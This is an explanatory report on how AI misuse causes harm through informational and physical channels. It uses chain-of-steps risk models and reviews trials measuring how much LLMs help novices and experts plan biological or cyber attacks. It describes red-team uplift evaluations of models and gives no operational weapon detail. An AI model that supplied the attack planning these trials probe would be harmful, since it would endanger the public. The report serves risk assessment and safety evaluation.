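# Informational and physical channels of harm from AI misuse

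## What separates informational from physical channels

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm through two broad channels. In the informational channel, the AI produces something, such as advice, a design, computer code or a forged voice, that they or their computers then act on. In the physical channel, the AI steers a machine that moves or acts in the world, such as a drone, a robot or a car. How much of the near-term danger comes through each channel bears on whether a government funds screening of synthetic DNA orders or detection of drones near airports, and on what an AI company tests before it releases a model.

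Misuse means deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. It excludes accidents and harm that an AI system causes against everyone's wishes. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word in much the same way, and treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Much of the present debate concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and operate software. An agent is a model that carries out many steps on its own with software tools.

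### Uplift, tacit knowledge and operational technology

Researchers who study the informational channel mostly want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices finish a task using the internet, and 15 of another 100 finish it using the internet and an LLM. The uplift is five percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5; a ratio of 1 would mean that the AI had no effect. Both figures depend on the alternative. The same LLM would provide more uplift if the comparison group had only textbooks, and perhaps none if that group had help from a patient expert.

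*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the word "uplift". In AI safety research, the question is whether a gain in ability creates or worsens a risk, while in research on human performance any measurable gain counts. An "uplift study" could therefore be about weapons or office work. To avoid this ambiguity, the paper proposes stating the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison each time.

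Uplift on a task is also different from added danger in the world. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term marginal risk for how far a model's release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. An LLM could double novices' success at one step of a plot and still add almost no marginal risk, because nearly all of them would fail at another step.

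That other step often requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing. A cook who has made a sauce fifty times can see when to take it off the heat, but writing "until it thickens" in the recipe doesn't teach anyone else to see it. Work in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical materials, requires a lot of this knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now supply some kinds of it, and can troubleshoot over video and sound while a person works. If that is also true in real lab work, the gap between having instructions and being able to follow them narrows. The channel is still informational, though, because a person does the physical work.

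Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines it broadly as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, including industrial control, building automation and transport systems. Whether a computer attack affects these systems matters a great deal to whether its harm is physical. An intruder can copy a utility's customer records without touching operational technology, but usually has to interfere with it to stop the pumps.

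### From information hazards to the 2018 report on malicious use

The idea that information can be dangerous in itself is much older than LLMs, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and classified it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a weapon's blueprint, while an idea hazard comes from a general notion that a capable person could work out alone. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because someone who wants to do damage faces a huge number of possible methods, and pointing to the potent ones shortens the search. This category matters for LLMs because it answers a common reply to worries about them, that the information is all on the internet anyway.

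The informational channel is wider than Bostrom's concept in one respect. Bostrom set false information aside, whereas fraud and propaganda run largely on falsehood.

The same paper has an early version of the two channels. Bostrom distinguished a "robot hazard", which derives largely from a robot's physical capabilities, from an "artificial intelligence hazard", which derives from a program's cognitive sophistication more than from any motors or arms it starts out with. His example of a robot hazard was a self-driving vehicle loaded with missiles that it could launch on its own initiative. His example of an artificial intelligence hazard was a superintelligent program that could only exchange text with its keepers and persuaded them to act for it. Neither example is misuse, because both machines act on their own initiative. The mechanism still applies to misuse, since a system with no body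 can cause physical events if someone else carries out the physical actions. Bostrom did not try to assess how common or serious any of these hazards were.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) surveyed misuse by people, building on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. It considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security covered attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking and phishing messages tailored to the victim. Physical security covered attacks on people and infrastructure, such as drone attacks. Political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked video.

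These domains classify attacks mainly by their target and only loosely by what the AI does. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the domains overlap, since AI-enabled hacking can target systems that control physical equipment and so injure people. They also mentioned Stuxnet, malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme from inside computers cut off from outside networks, where it could receive no further commands. Stuxnet did not involve an LLM, but it is a clear precedent for software causing physical damage.

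In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI for hacking; the known examples were demonstrations by security researchers. Groups such as the Islamic State had already attacked with drones, but people piloted them, and Brundage and colleagues noted that this threat existed independently of AI. They also expected software and research findings to spread more easily than hardware, because they are easy to copy, while hardware costs money and passes through manufacturers and shops, where governments can regulate it. At the time, one company held about 70% of the world market in consumer drones.

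Public attention focused on physical attacks. The World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world*, an article about the 2018 findings, opened with them as "the biggest concern" and gave hacked self-driving cars as the example, although Brundage and colleagues had listed digital security first. A hacked car is hard to classify because the attacker gets in through code but the damage is a crash.

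### How AI contributes, and where the damage lands

The question of whether the hacked car is a digital or physical threat has to be split in two: what the AI contributed, and where the damage occurred. The table shows the contribution in its rows and the damage in its columns.

| | Damage to money, data or opinion | Damage to bodies or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI supplies information** | A scam: an LLM writes the messages and the victim sends the money | Biological advice: an LLM answers questions, people do the laboratory work and others fall ill. A hacked water utility: AI helps intruders into the network and the utility's own equipment fails |
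| **AI steers a machine** | A mobile robot that secretly records a household | An AI-guided drone that injures people |

The two answers match for the scam and the drone, so neither case causes confusion. Most of the arguments start with the top right cell. Biological advice is text, like a scam message, but the harm is bodily and reaches its victims through the physical actions of people. At the water utility, nobody needs to take physical action, because the equipment is already connected and follows commands from its controllers.

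*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI that senses and acts in the physical world, takes the spying robot seriously because a robot can follow people where a fixed camera cannot. It classes the robot as an "informational" risk, which is reasonable for its purpose because it names risks after the damage, but in this report the same robot belongs to the physical channel. In a passage on accidents, the survey also says that AI without a body can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". The word "directly" is crucial for misuse, because the biological case and the water utility are both indirect, and either could be worse than anything a single robot could do.

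NIST's draft uses a different grouping, with a category of test called "physical environment" that covers both channels. Its two examples are a model that advises a person through a procedure in a biology lab, which is informational, and a model that flies a drone to a target, which is physical. Grouping them is reasonable for planning tests, since both need real equipment and somebody to watch what happens, but comparing the risk from each channel requires separating them.

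Some cases are hard to assign to one row. An agent that breaks into a control network and then opens valves one after another is close to steering a machine. This report counts it as informational because the agent issues commands that other computers act on, whereas the AI in a drone guides the movement itself, but the opposite choice would be defensible. Automated laboratories raise a similar difficulty. An LLM that drafts a protocol for staff to run supplies information, while one that drives the laboratory's robots directly falls under the physical channel. The hacked car belongs in the top row if an attacker uses an LLM to find a way into its software, and in the bottom row if the attacker gets the car's own AI to drive into a crowd.

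### Two senses of "information alone"

The claim that most of the risk comes from information alone may mean two things. In the narrow sense, no physical step occurs between the AI and the damage, which covers only the top left cell. In the wide sense, AI supplies only information and other people or machines do the rest, which covers the whole top row.

The narrow and wide senses of "informational" can give very different results. Suppose an analyst expects 100 units of harm from AI misuse over some period (the numbers are invented): 35 from scams and the like, 30 from biological advice, 20 from attacks on utilities, 5 from spying robots and 10 from drones. Information alone then accounts for 35% of the harm in the narrow sense and 85% (35 + 30 + 20) in the wide sense, which leaves 15% for the physical channel. But damage to bodies and equipment makes up 60% (30 + 20 + 10), so a second analyst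 could call the same risk mostly physical without disagreeing with the first about the facts.

If the first analyst becomes more worried about biology and doubles that entry to 60, the total rises to 130. This single change lowers the narrow share of "information alone" to 35/130, about 27%, and raises the wide share to 115/130, about 88%.

Estimates also depend on which systems they cover. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) covers only general-purpose systems and excludes AI built for a narrow harmful task. The NIST draft is also limited to large general-purpose models. These limits are sensible for people who write rules for LLMs, but they would exclude a purpose-built targeting program for a drone, so an estimate that used them would make the physical channel look smaller.

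Goldstein and Sastry also separate three questions about any malicious use: whether a system can do it, how well it does it compared with other means, and whether people really use it that way. The cells of the table differ greatly in which of these questions have answers. Bengio and colleagues describe harm from AI-written scams as well documented, though systematic data on how common it is remain scarce. For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly about what models can do in tests, because laws, treaties and the danger of the work limit realistic trials. Comparing the two cells therefore means comparing recorded harm with possible harm, and recorded harm will tend to look larger in a count of incidents and smaller in a list of catastrophes.

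From here on, this report uses "informational channel" in the wide sense. The term covers biology, where the trials test what an LLM adds to people's own work, and cyberattacks, including those on operational technology. "Purely informational harm" is used in the narrow sense, which fits most fraud, propaganda and data theft. Forecasts and official assessments can use either sense, so any share drawn from them needs a label showing which one applies.

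The wide sense risks overstatement because it names a whole chain of events after one link. NIST points out that harm to public safety often follows a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A person with excellent biological advice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think these remain serious obstacles for a novice.

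## Risk models: what information adds when physical steps remain

Analysts often represent obstacles like these as a chain. A plot causes harm only if every necessary step succeeds, so its chance of success is the chance of the first step, multiplied by the chance of the second given success at the first, and so on to the end. Expected harm over some period is then:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

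AI can affect any of these terms. An LLM that explains a procedure raises the chance of success, and one that makes a plot look feasible may raise the number of attempts. A biological design tool, a specialised AI model that predicts or designs biological molecules or sequences, might raise severity.

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) divides the biological chain into a planning phase, done on a screen or in a notebook, and a physical phase, in which people obtain materials and work with them. The informational channel acts mainly on planning, so two steps, "knowledge" and "hands-on work", are enough to show what information adds.

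### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Without AI, someone has a 0.2 chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and then a 0.05 chance of completing the hands-on work. AI raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 0.8 and may also help with the hands-on work. The last row of the table multiplies the chance of hands-on success by 1.4. This is close to the central estimate from a laboratory trial with novices, but that trial's margin of error includes no effect.

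| | Knowledge | Hands-on work | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| AI helps with knowledge | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| AI makes knowledge certain | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AI helps with knowledge and hands-on work | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.056 |

The hands-on step limits the whole chain's probability of success. Without help at the bench, that probability is only 0.05 even with perfect knowledge. If an LLM has already raised knowledge to 0.8, improving it further can add at most one percentage point, and any larger gain has to come from the physical step.

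Information can matter even when most attempts still fail. If the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, quadrupling the chance at one step quadruples the overall chance, however hard the other steps are. When the overall chance rises from 0.01 to 0.04, 96 attempts in 100 still fail, but four times as many succeed. The high failure rate matters more to someone judging whether a particular novice is dangerous, while the fourfold increase matters more to a government that expects many attempts.

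Help at one step also increases the effect of help at the other. The 1.4-fold gain in hands-on work adds 1.6 percentage points once AI has raised knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8, but would have added only 0.4 points if knowledge had stayed at 0.2.

The result depends heavily on how likely people are to acquire the knowledge without a chatbot. Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot offers is already available online, in laboratory guides, videos and scientific papers. If people with an internet connection already have a 0.5 chance of acquiring the knowledge, raising it to 0.8 multiplies the chance of success by 1.6 instead of 4.

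### More attempts, repeated tries and linked steps

Suppose 10 groups make an attempt in a decade and each success causes 100 units of harm. Expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 100 = 10 units without AI, and 56 units if AI helps with both steps. If AI also leads 20 more groups to try, and they are as able as the first 10, expected harm rises to 168 units. But groups previously deterred by the difficulty are probably less able. If they have a 0.01 chance of succeeding at the hands-on work, which AI raises to 0.014, they add 20 × 0.8 × 0.014 × 100 = 22.4 units, for a total of about 78.

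Multiplying the average success rates of two steps gives the share of people who can complete both only if the steps are independent. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 200 have the knowledge and 50 have the manual skill. If the two are unrelated, about 10 people have both. If the 50 skilled people are all trained biologists who already have the knowledge, 50 people have both, and an LLM that gives the knowledge to the other 800 people doesn't increase that number. If none of the skilled people has the knowledge, nobody can complete the chain at first, and AI could raise the number to as many as 50. The averages are the same in all three cases, so measuring each step in a separate group of people can't distinguish between them.

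Repeated attempts can weaken the ceiling. Batalis draws the pathway as a line but warns that in real work people backtrack and repeat steps. If a single try has a 0.05 chance of success, and 20 tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But if someone keeps making the same unnoticed mistake, the tries are far from independent, and the true figure could stay close to 5%. An LLM that can diagnose a failure might therefore matter more than one that only supplies instructions.

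Attackers' choices are a further problem for these models. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, which reviewed a US government model from 2006, concluded that event trees alone are insufficient to model terrorism. An event tree is a branching version of the chain, with a probability at each fork. Engineers use such trees for nuclear reactors, where parts don't adapt to safeguards. But an attacker who finds one step blocked may well look for another route, so a low probability of success on one path can make attackers more likely to try a different one.

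### Weak actors, strong actors and the number of steps

The example so far has treated would-be attackers as nearly alike. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a chain model to compare amateurs, trained scientists and governments. Actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors are numerous and powerful ones rare. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the expected perpetrator of a biological attack is still a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

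Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If every actor tries once, a five-step chain produces an expected 0.01 successes from the weak group (1,000 × 0.1^5) and 5.9 from the strong group (10 × 0.9^5). With only two steps, the weak group's expected successes rise to 10 and the strong group's to 8.1.

An LLM that makes success at the knowledge step nearly certain has much the same effect as removing that step, so it shifts risk towards the many less capable actors. The size of the shift depends on which step is hardest, because Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. If that step is hands-on work, most amateurs will still fail at it.

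In their evidence review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) also expect the benefits of AI to differ by actor. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but still lack practical ability, while organised groups can pool their skills to act on the same information. States gain less in proportion because they start from a high level, but a small improvement may matter more in absolute terms. The chain gives the same result. A state programme with a 0.9 chance of having the knowledge and a 0.5 chance of completing the hands-on work succeeds 45% of the time, and perfect knowledge would raise that to 50%. This is only a 1.1-fold gain, but it adds five percentage points, compared with three for the novice when AI raised the chance of having the knowledge from 0.2 to 0.8.

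Chan and colleagues also warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer analysis and laboratory work. A large ratio from a written test applies to the knowledge step of the chain and gives little information about the hands-on step.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree about how low the chance of success is at the hands-on step. Those who think it is very low rely mostly on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concluded that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves the expected results, however much a government spends.

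Part of the evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists, which she discussed in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She described a Soviet centre, opened in the 1970s, where leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. When she asked former scientists whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy, but changed their minds after talking through each stage.

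Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* responds to claims about AI. Its main example is a Soviet plant that received extensive written protocols and samples for a weapon designed elsewhere, but still took five years to achieve production. The designers had to come and work beside the plant's staff to fill the gaps in knowledge, and adapting the process to the site then took three years of experiments. She argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, some to a team, which loses it when it breaks up, and some to the way an organisation runs. An LLM can supply only instructions, and a novice can't tell which of them are wrong. Even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and conditions.

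Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that even together, information and expertise did not guarantee that a bioweapons programme would succeed, because the way work was managed and organised could also help or wreck it. Smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, faced the same constraints.

Others share this scepticism. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned almost entirely through apprenticeship. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a myth the idea that amateur biology would give terrorists the means to do harm. It quotes a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. That record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, though those forecasts were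 about cheaper kits, and an LLM differs from a kit in that it answers a user's questions.

On the other side, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these they identify elements of technical success that a model can put into words. In dialogues with three models from 2024, they judged the guidance on a virology laboratory task to be accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects LLMs to replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience, and calls this lowering of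 barriers the most immediate misuse risk.

Brent and McKelvey's bomb-maker shows that a determined person can sometimes complete difficult practical work. But the chain requires an estimate of how often such people succeed, and case studies rarely cover those who gave up. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology, because living material responds to its surroundings and to how people handle it. An accurate explanation in the dialogues is evidence about the knowledge step. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, which makes that step easier still, but this doesn't show whether people can do the lab work.

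The historical argument has its own weaknesses. The long timetables of the Soviet and American programmes may overstate the barrier for a group with smaller aims, because those programmes were developing weapons for factory production and military use, and such a group might not need every stage. At the Soviet plant, having experienced people present did help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk. A model that comments on a camera feed, as Bengio and colleagues describe, might provide some of the same help, and no programme in her history had one.

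Old cases can't settle whether information from AI models helps enough with the physical steps, and measuring this is hard. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts listed tacit knowledge among the features of biology that complicate testing AI models.

The two sides also disagree about how many difficult steps there are. Suppose the hands-on work has five stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success (again an invented figure). The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%, which supports the historians' view that long programmes usually fail. But if AI raises the chance at each stage to 0.6, the total rises to 8%, so modest help at each stage makes overall success about 2.5 times as likely. Now suppose that one of the five stages, such as keeping a secret team working together, has a 0.05 chance of success that AI can't improve. The same help with the other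 four raises the total only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the people in question face a very difficult stage that AI can't make easier.

### Why cyberattacks have a shorter chain

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces several AI risks from a hazard, through an event, to a consequence. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For cyberattacks, the hazard is also a capable model, but the event can take place entirely on computers. Chin therefore lists the source of CBRN risk as humans and the source of cyber risk as "variable", since AI could in theory conduct an attack without human involvement. The pathways show where a safeguard could interrupt each process,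 but they don't show which risk is larger because they contain no probabilities.

Chin's two historical precedents fit the same division. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others, and investigators blamed someone with expert skills and sophisticated laboratory equipment. The other precedent is Stuxnet, in which software did the damage.

The chain for a cyberattack is shorter mainly in its physical part, and it can still take many steps. In biology, a person has to carry out an LLM's instructions by hand, whereas in a cyberattack the code a model writes can be the next step, and an agent can run it. If AI raises both terms in the worked example to 0.8, the chain succeeds 64% of the time, well above the 5% ceiling that hands-on work imposed. Retrying is also faster. Twenty tries that would take a novice months at a bench might take software an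 afternoon, and an error message often shows what went wrong.

This is also why cyber risk is easier to quantify. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to give a result in dollars per year. The chance of success is calculated from a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before.

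The model accounts for AI using two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking contests, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For a given task, experts estimated how each term in the model would change if attackers had an AI able to solve it. They gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. A computer then drew thousands of values from these ranges and multiplied them through the chain to produce a spread of possible losses for each level of AI ability.

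*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of the same method, defends relying on expert judgement on the grounds that some AI threats have no historical data from which to estimate risk, and that the US nuclear regulator also asks experts to estimate the risks of power plants.

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI at the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The researchers separate "efficacy uplift", the gain in the chance of success, from "volume uplift", the gain in the number of attacks. In the invented example above, with 20 equally able newcomers, efficacy uplift is 5.6 and volume uplift is 3, which multiply to give the 16.8-fold rise from 10 units to 168.

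The figures are much less reliable than the method makes them look. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an LLM playing five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. Where they could compare the two, the LLM's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

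Neither set of tasks tests the ability to deceive people, which weakens the phishing result in particular. AI appeared to reduce risk in two scenarios, perhaps partly because the LLM tended to give ranges that were too narrow. The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities, and the "current" AI they represent dates from October 2025. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

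Two of the nine scenarios involve sabotage of critical infrastructure, where attackers move from an office network into operational technology. In the model of a large facility, the simulated experts judged that the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, and that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. The step that limited AI's help was therefore in software, even though the damage would be physical. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure may kill people, but they measure harm only in money.

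None of the nine scenarios involves AI steering a drone, robot or vehicle, and Chin mentions autonomous weapons in only one sentence. A chain for such an attack would almost reverse the biological one. The attacker would first have to obtain and prepare a machine, with little help from the AI that steers it, and the AI would then raise the chance of reaching the target.

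## Trials of AI help with biology on paper and on computers

Knowledge is the easiest step of the biological chain to test, because people can answer questions or write plans without entering a laboratory or touching anything dangerous. Most trials of this kind give one group an LLM and another only the internet, then score what each group writes.

In an early trial from 2024, RAND asked teams to play attackers and plan a biological attack, an exercise called red-teaming. In another that year, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested 50 experts and 50 students. Later trials used much stronger models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems. In the Amazon study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected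 whole attack plans.

The AI company Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the company's report on what the model can do and what risks it poses. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared generalist biologists with specialists when both had access to the model, and it repeated the comparison for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of Beam, a model that anyone can download and run.

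| Trial | Participants | Comparison | AI | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams playing attackers | Internet only | LLMs of summer 2023 | Viability of attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet only | GPT-4 | Accuracy, out of 10 | Up 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy on eight sets of tasks | About 5% without LLMs, over 17% with them |
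| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts in the biology part | Internet only | An unreleased model | Experts' scores for attack plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 PhD-level biologists with the model | 6 with internet only, 10 with an older model | Claude Mythos Preview | Score for a written virology protocol | 0.64, against 0.37 with internet only; no protocol complete |
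| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 3 generalist teams | 3 specialist teams, also with the model | Claude Mythos 5 | Experts' scores for a plan to protect a crop | 2 generalist teams beat all the specialists |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | 3 generalist teams | 2 specialist teams, also with the model | Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | Specialists slightly ahead |
| Reflection AI | 10 people without a science background | 10 similar people with another LLM | Beam, against Kimi K3 | Expert's score for a laboratory plan | Median of zero in both groups |

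The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models tested are more than three years old. For RAND's trial, Gupta and colleagues give a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Chan and colleagues describe OpenAI's result as at most a mild uplift. Neither trial showed that LLMs were useless to an attacker.

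### Novices answering hard questions

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the risk ratio used elsewhere in this report. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or 18% accuracy, so the risk ratio is about 3.5. That is still a large effect, but novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

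The tasks were difficult, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with LLMs, while experts without LLMs scored 22.2%. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with LLMs, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. The exception was general molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with LLMs scored 25.3%.

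These comparisons with experts are less impressive than they look. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The novices' scores on these question sets also come from just ten people, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, who alternated between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and mostly did one coding task each. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the people answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for results, so they had little reason to cheat. But they also had little reason to struggle through a virology paper when they had no LLM, which may have lowered the internet-only scores.

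LLMs gave no significant advantage in one long virology exercise, where all the participants received the main scientific paper they needed. The internet-only group scored 58% and the LLM group 53%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper meant participants mainly had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the help LLMs give is in finding the right source, which fits Bostrom's point that public information can still be hard to locate. However, this was only one task, and the organisers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

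LLMs working alone usually did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. An automated reading of participants' notes found that 83% of those with LLMs tried to check the answers, but checking doesn't help much if you can't tell which of two confidently worded answers is right. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The novices' judgement was therefore part of what limited their scores, and a measure of how much an LLM helps a person can understate how well the LLM performs alone.

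That gap matters because models have improved since. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% in the original tests of the virology benchmark, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 on a version of the same benchmark. Models now commonly beat experts on tests like these, and doing so no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one.

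### People writing whole plans

Writing a plan is harder for a novice than answering a question, because the writer has to notice what is missing. Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field (the nuclear part had no minimum), and gave them the role of an attacker with a small budget. The full study had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned with internet access only, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it and then used it to revise their plans.

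Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas and did not meet this standard. Only the radiological plans did, and their uplift was no longer material in a retest after Amazon changed the model and its filters.

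The biology result is the best evidence that a large gain on test questions doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in attack planning. The trial had many more participants than the others, and its graders were blinded. A smaller gain would have failed the trial's strict standard, so the result doesn't prove that there was no effect. The trial also used a different model from those in Zhang's study, which may partly explain why their results differ.

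Anthropic found a clearer benefit among people with PhD-level training. In the Mythos Preview trial, they had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. The average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues report that, in previous company trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 also gave notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but they criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

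The protocols still failed. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the whole procedure, and people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes. The best protocol contained two. The average was 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 appeared to do worse than the older Opus 4.5, which is a sign of how noisy results from groups of ten are, although the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours.

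Under the chain model, people can get most points right on average and still have almost no chance of getting them all right. If the 18 points are equally hard and independent, a person who averages 4.3 mistakes gets each point right about 76% of the time and all 18 right about 0.7% of the time (0.76^18). With 6.6 mistakes, the chance of getting all 18 right is about 0.03%. Under these assumptions, the better model raises the chance of a flawless protocol more than twentyfold, but the chance remains below 1%. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result, fewer than 1.8 mistakes, corresponds to about 15%, so a few more improvements of similar size would matter a great deal. Real mistakes aren't independent, and a skilled person might discover some of them at the bench.

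Anthropic ran two further trials in which participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. Neither system card describes a comparison group that had only the internet. In the first trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview, and the graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

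At the other end of the skill range, Reflection AI gave 20 people five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The mean score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without this person, the Kimi mean would be about 1.1.

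Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't really show that, because no group worked with the internet alone, but it does show that most novices made little or no progress with either model. The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and if many people try, the few who do well matter more than the median.

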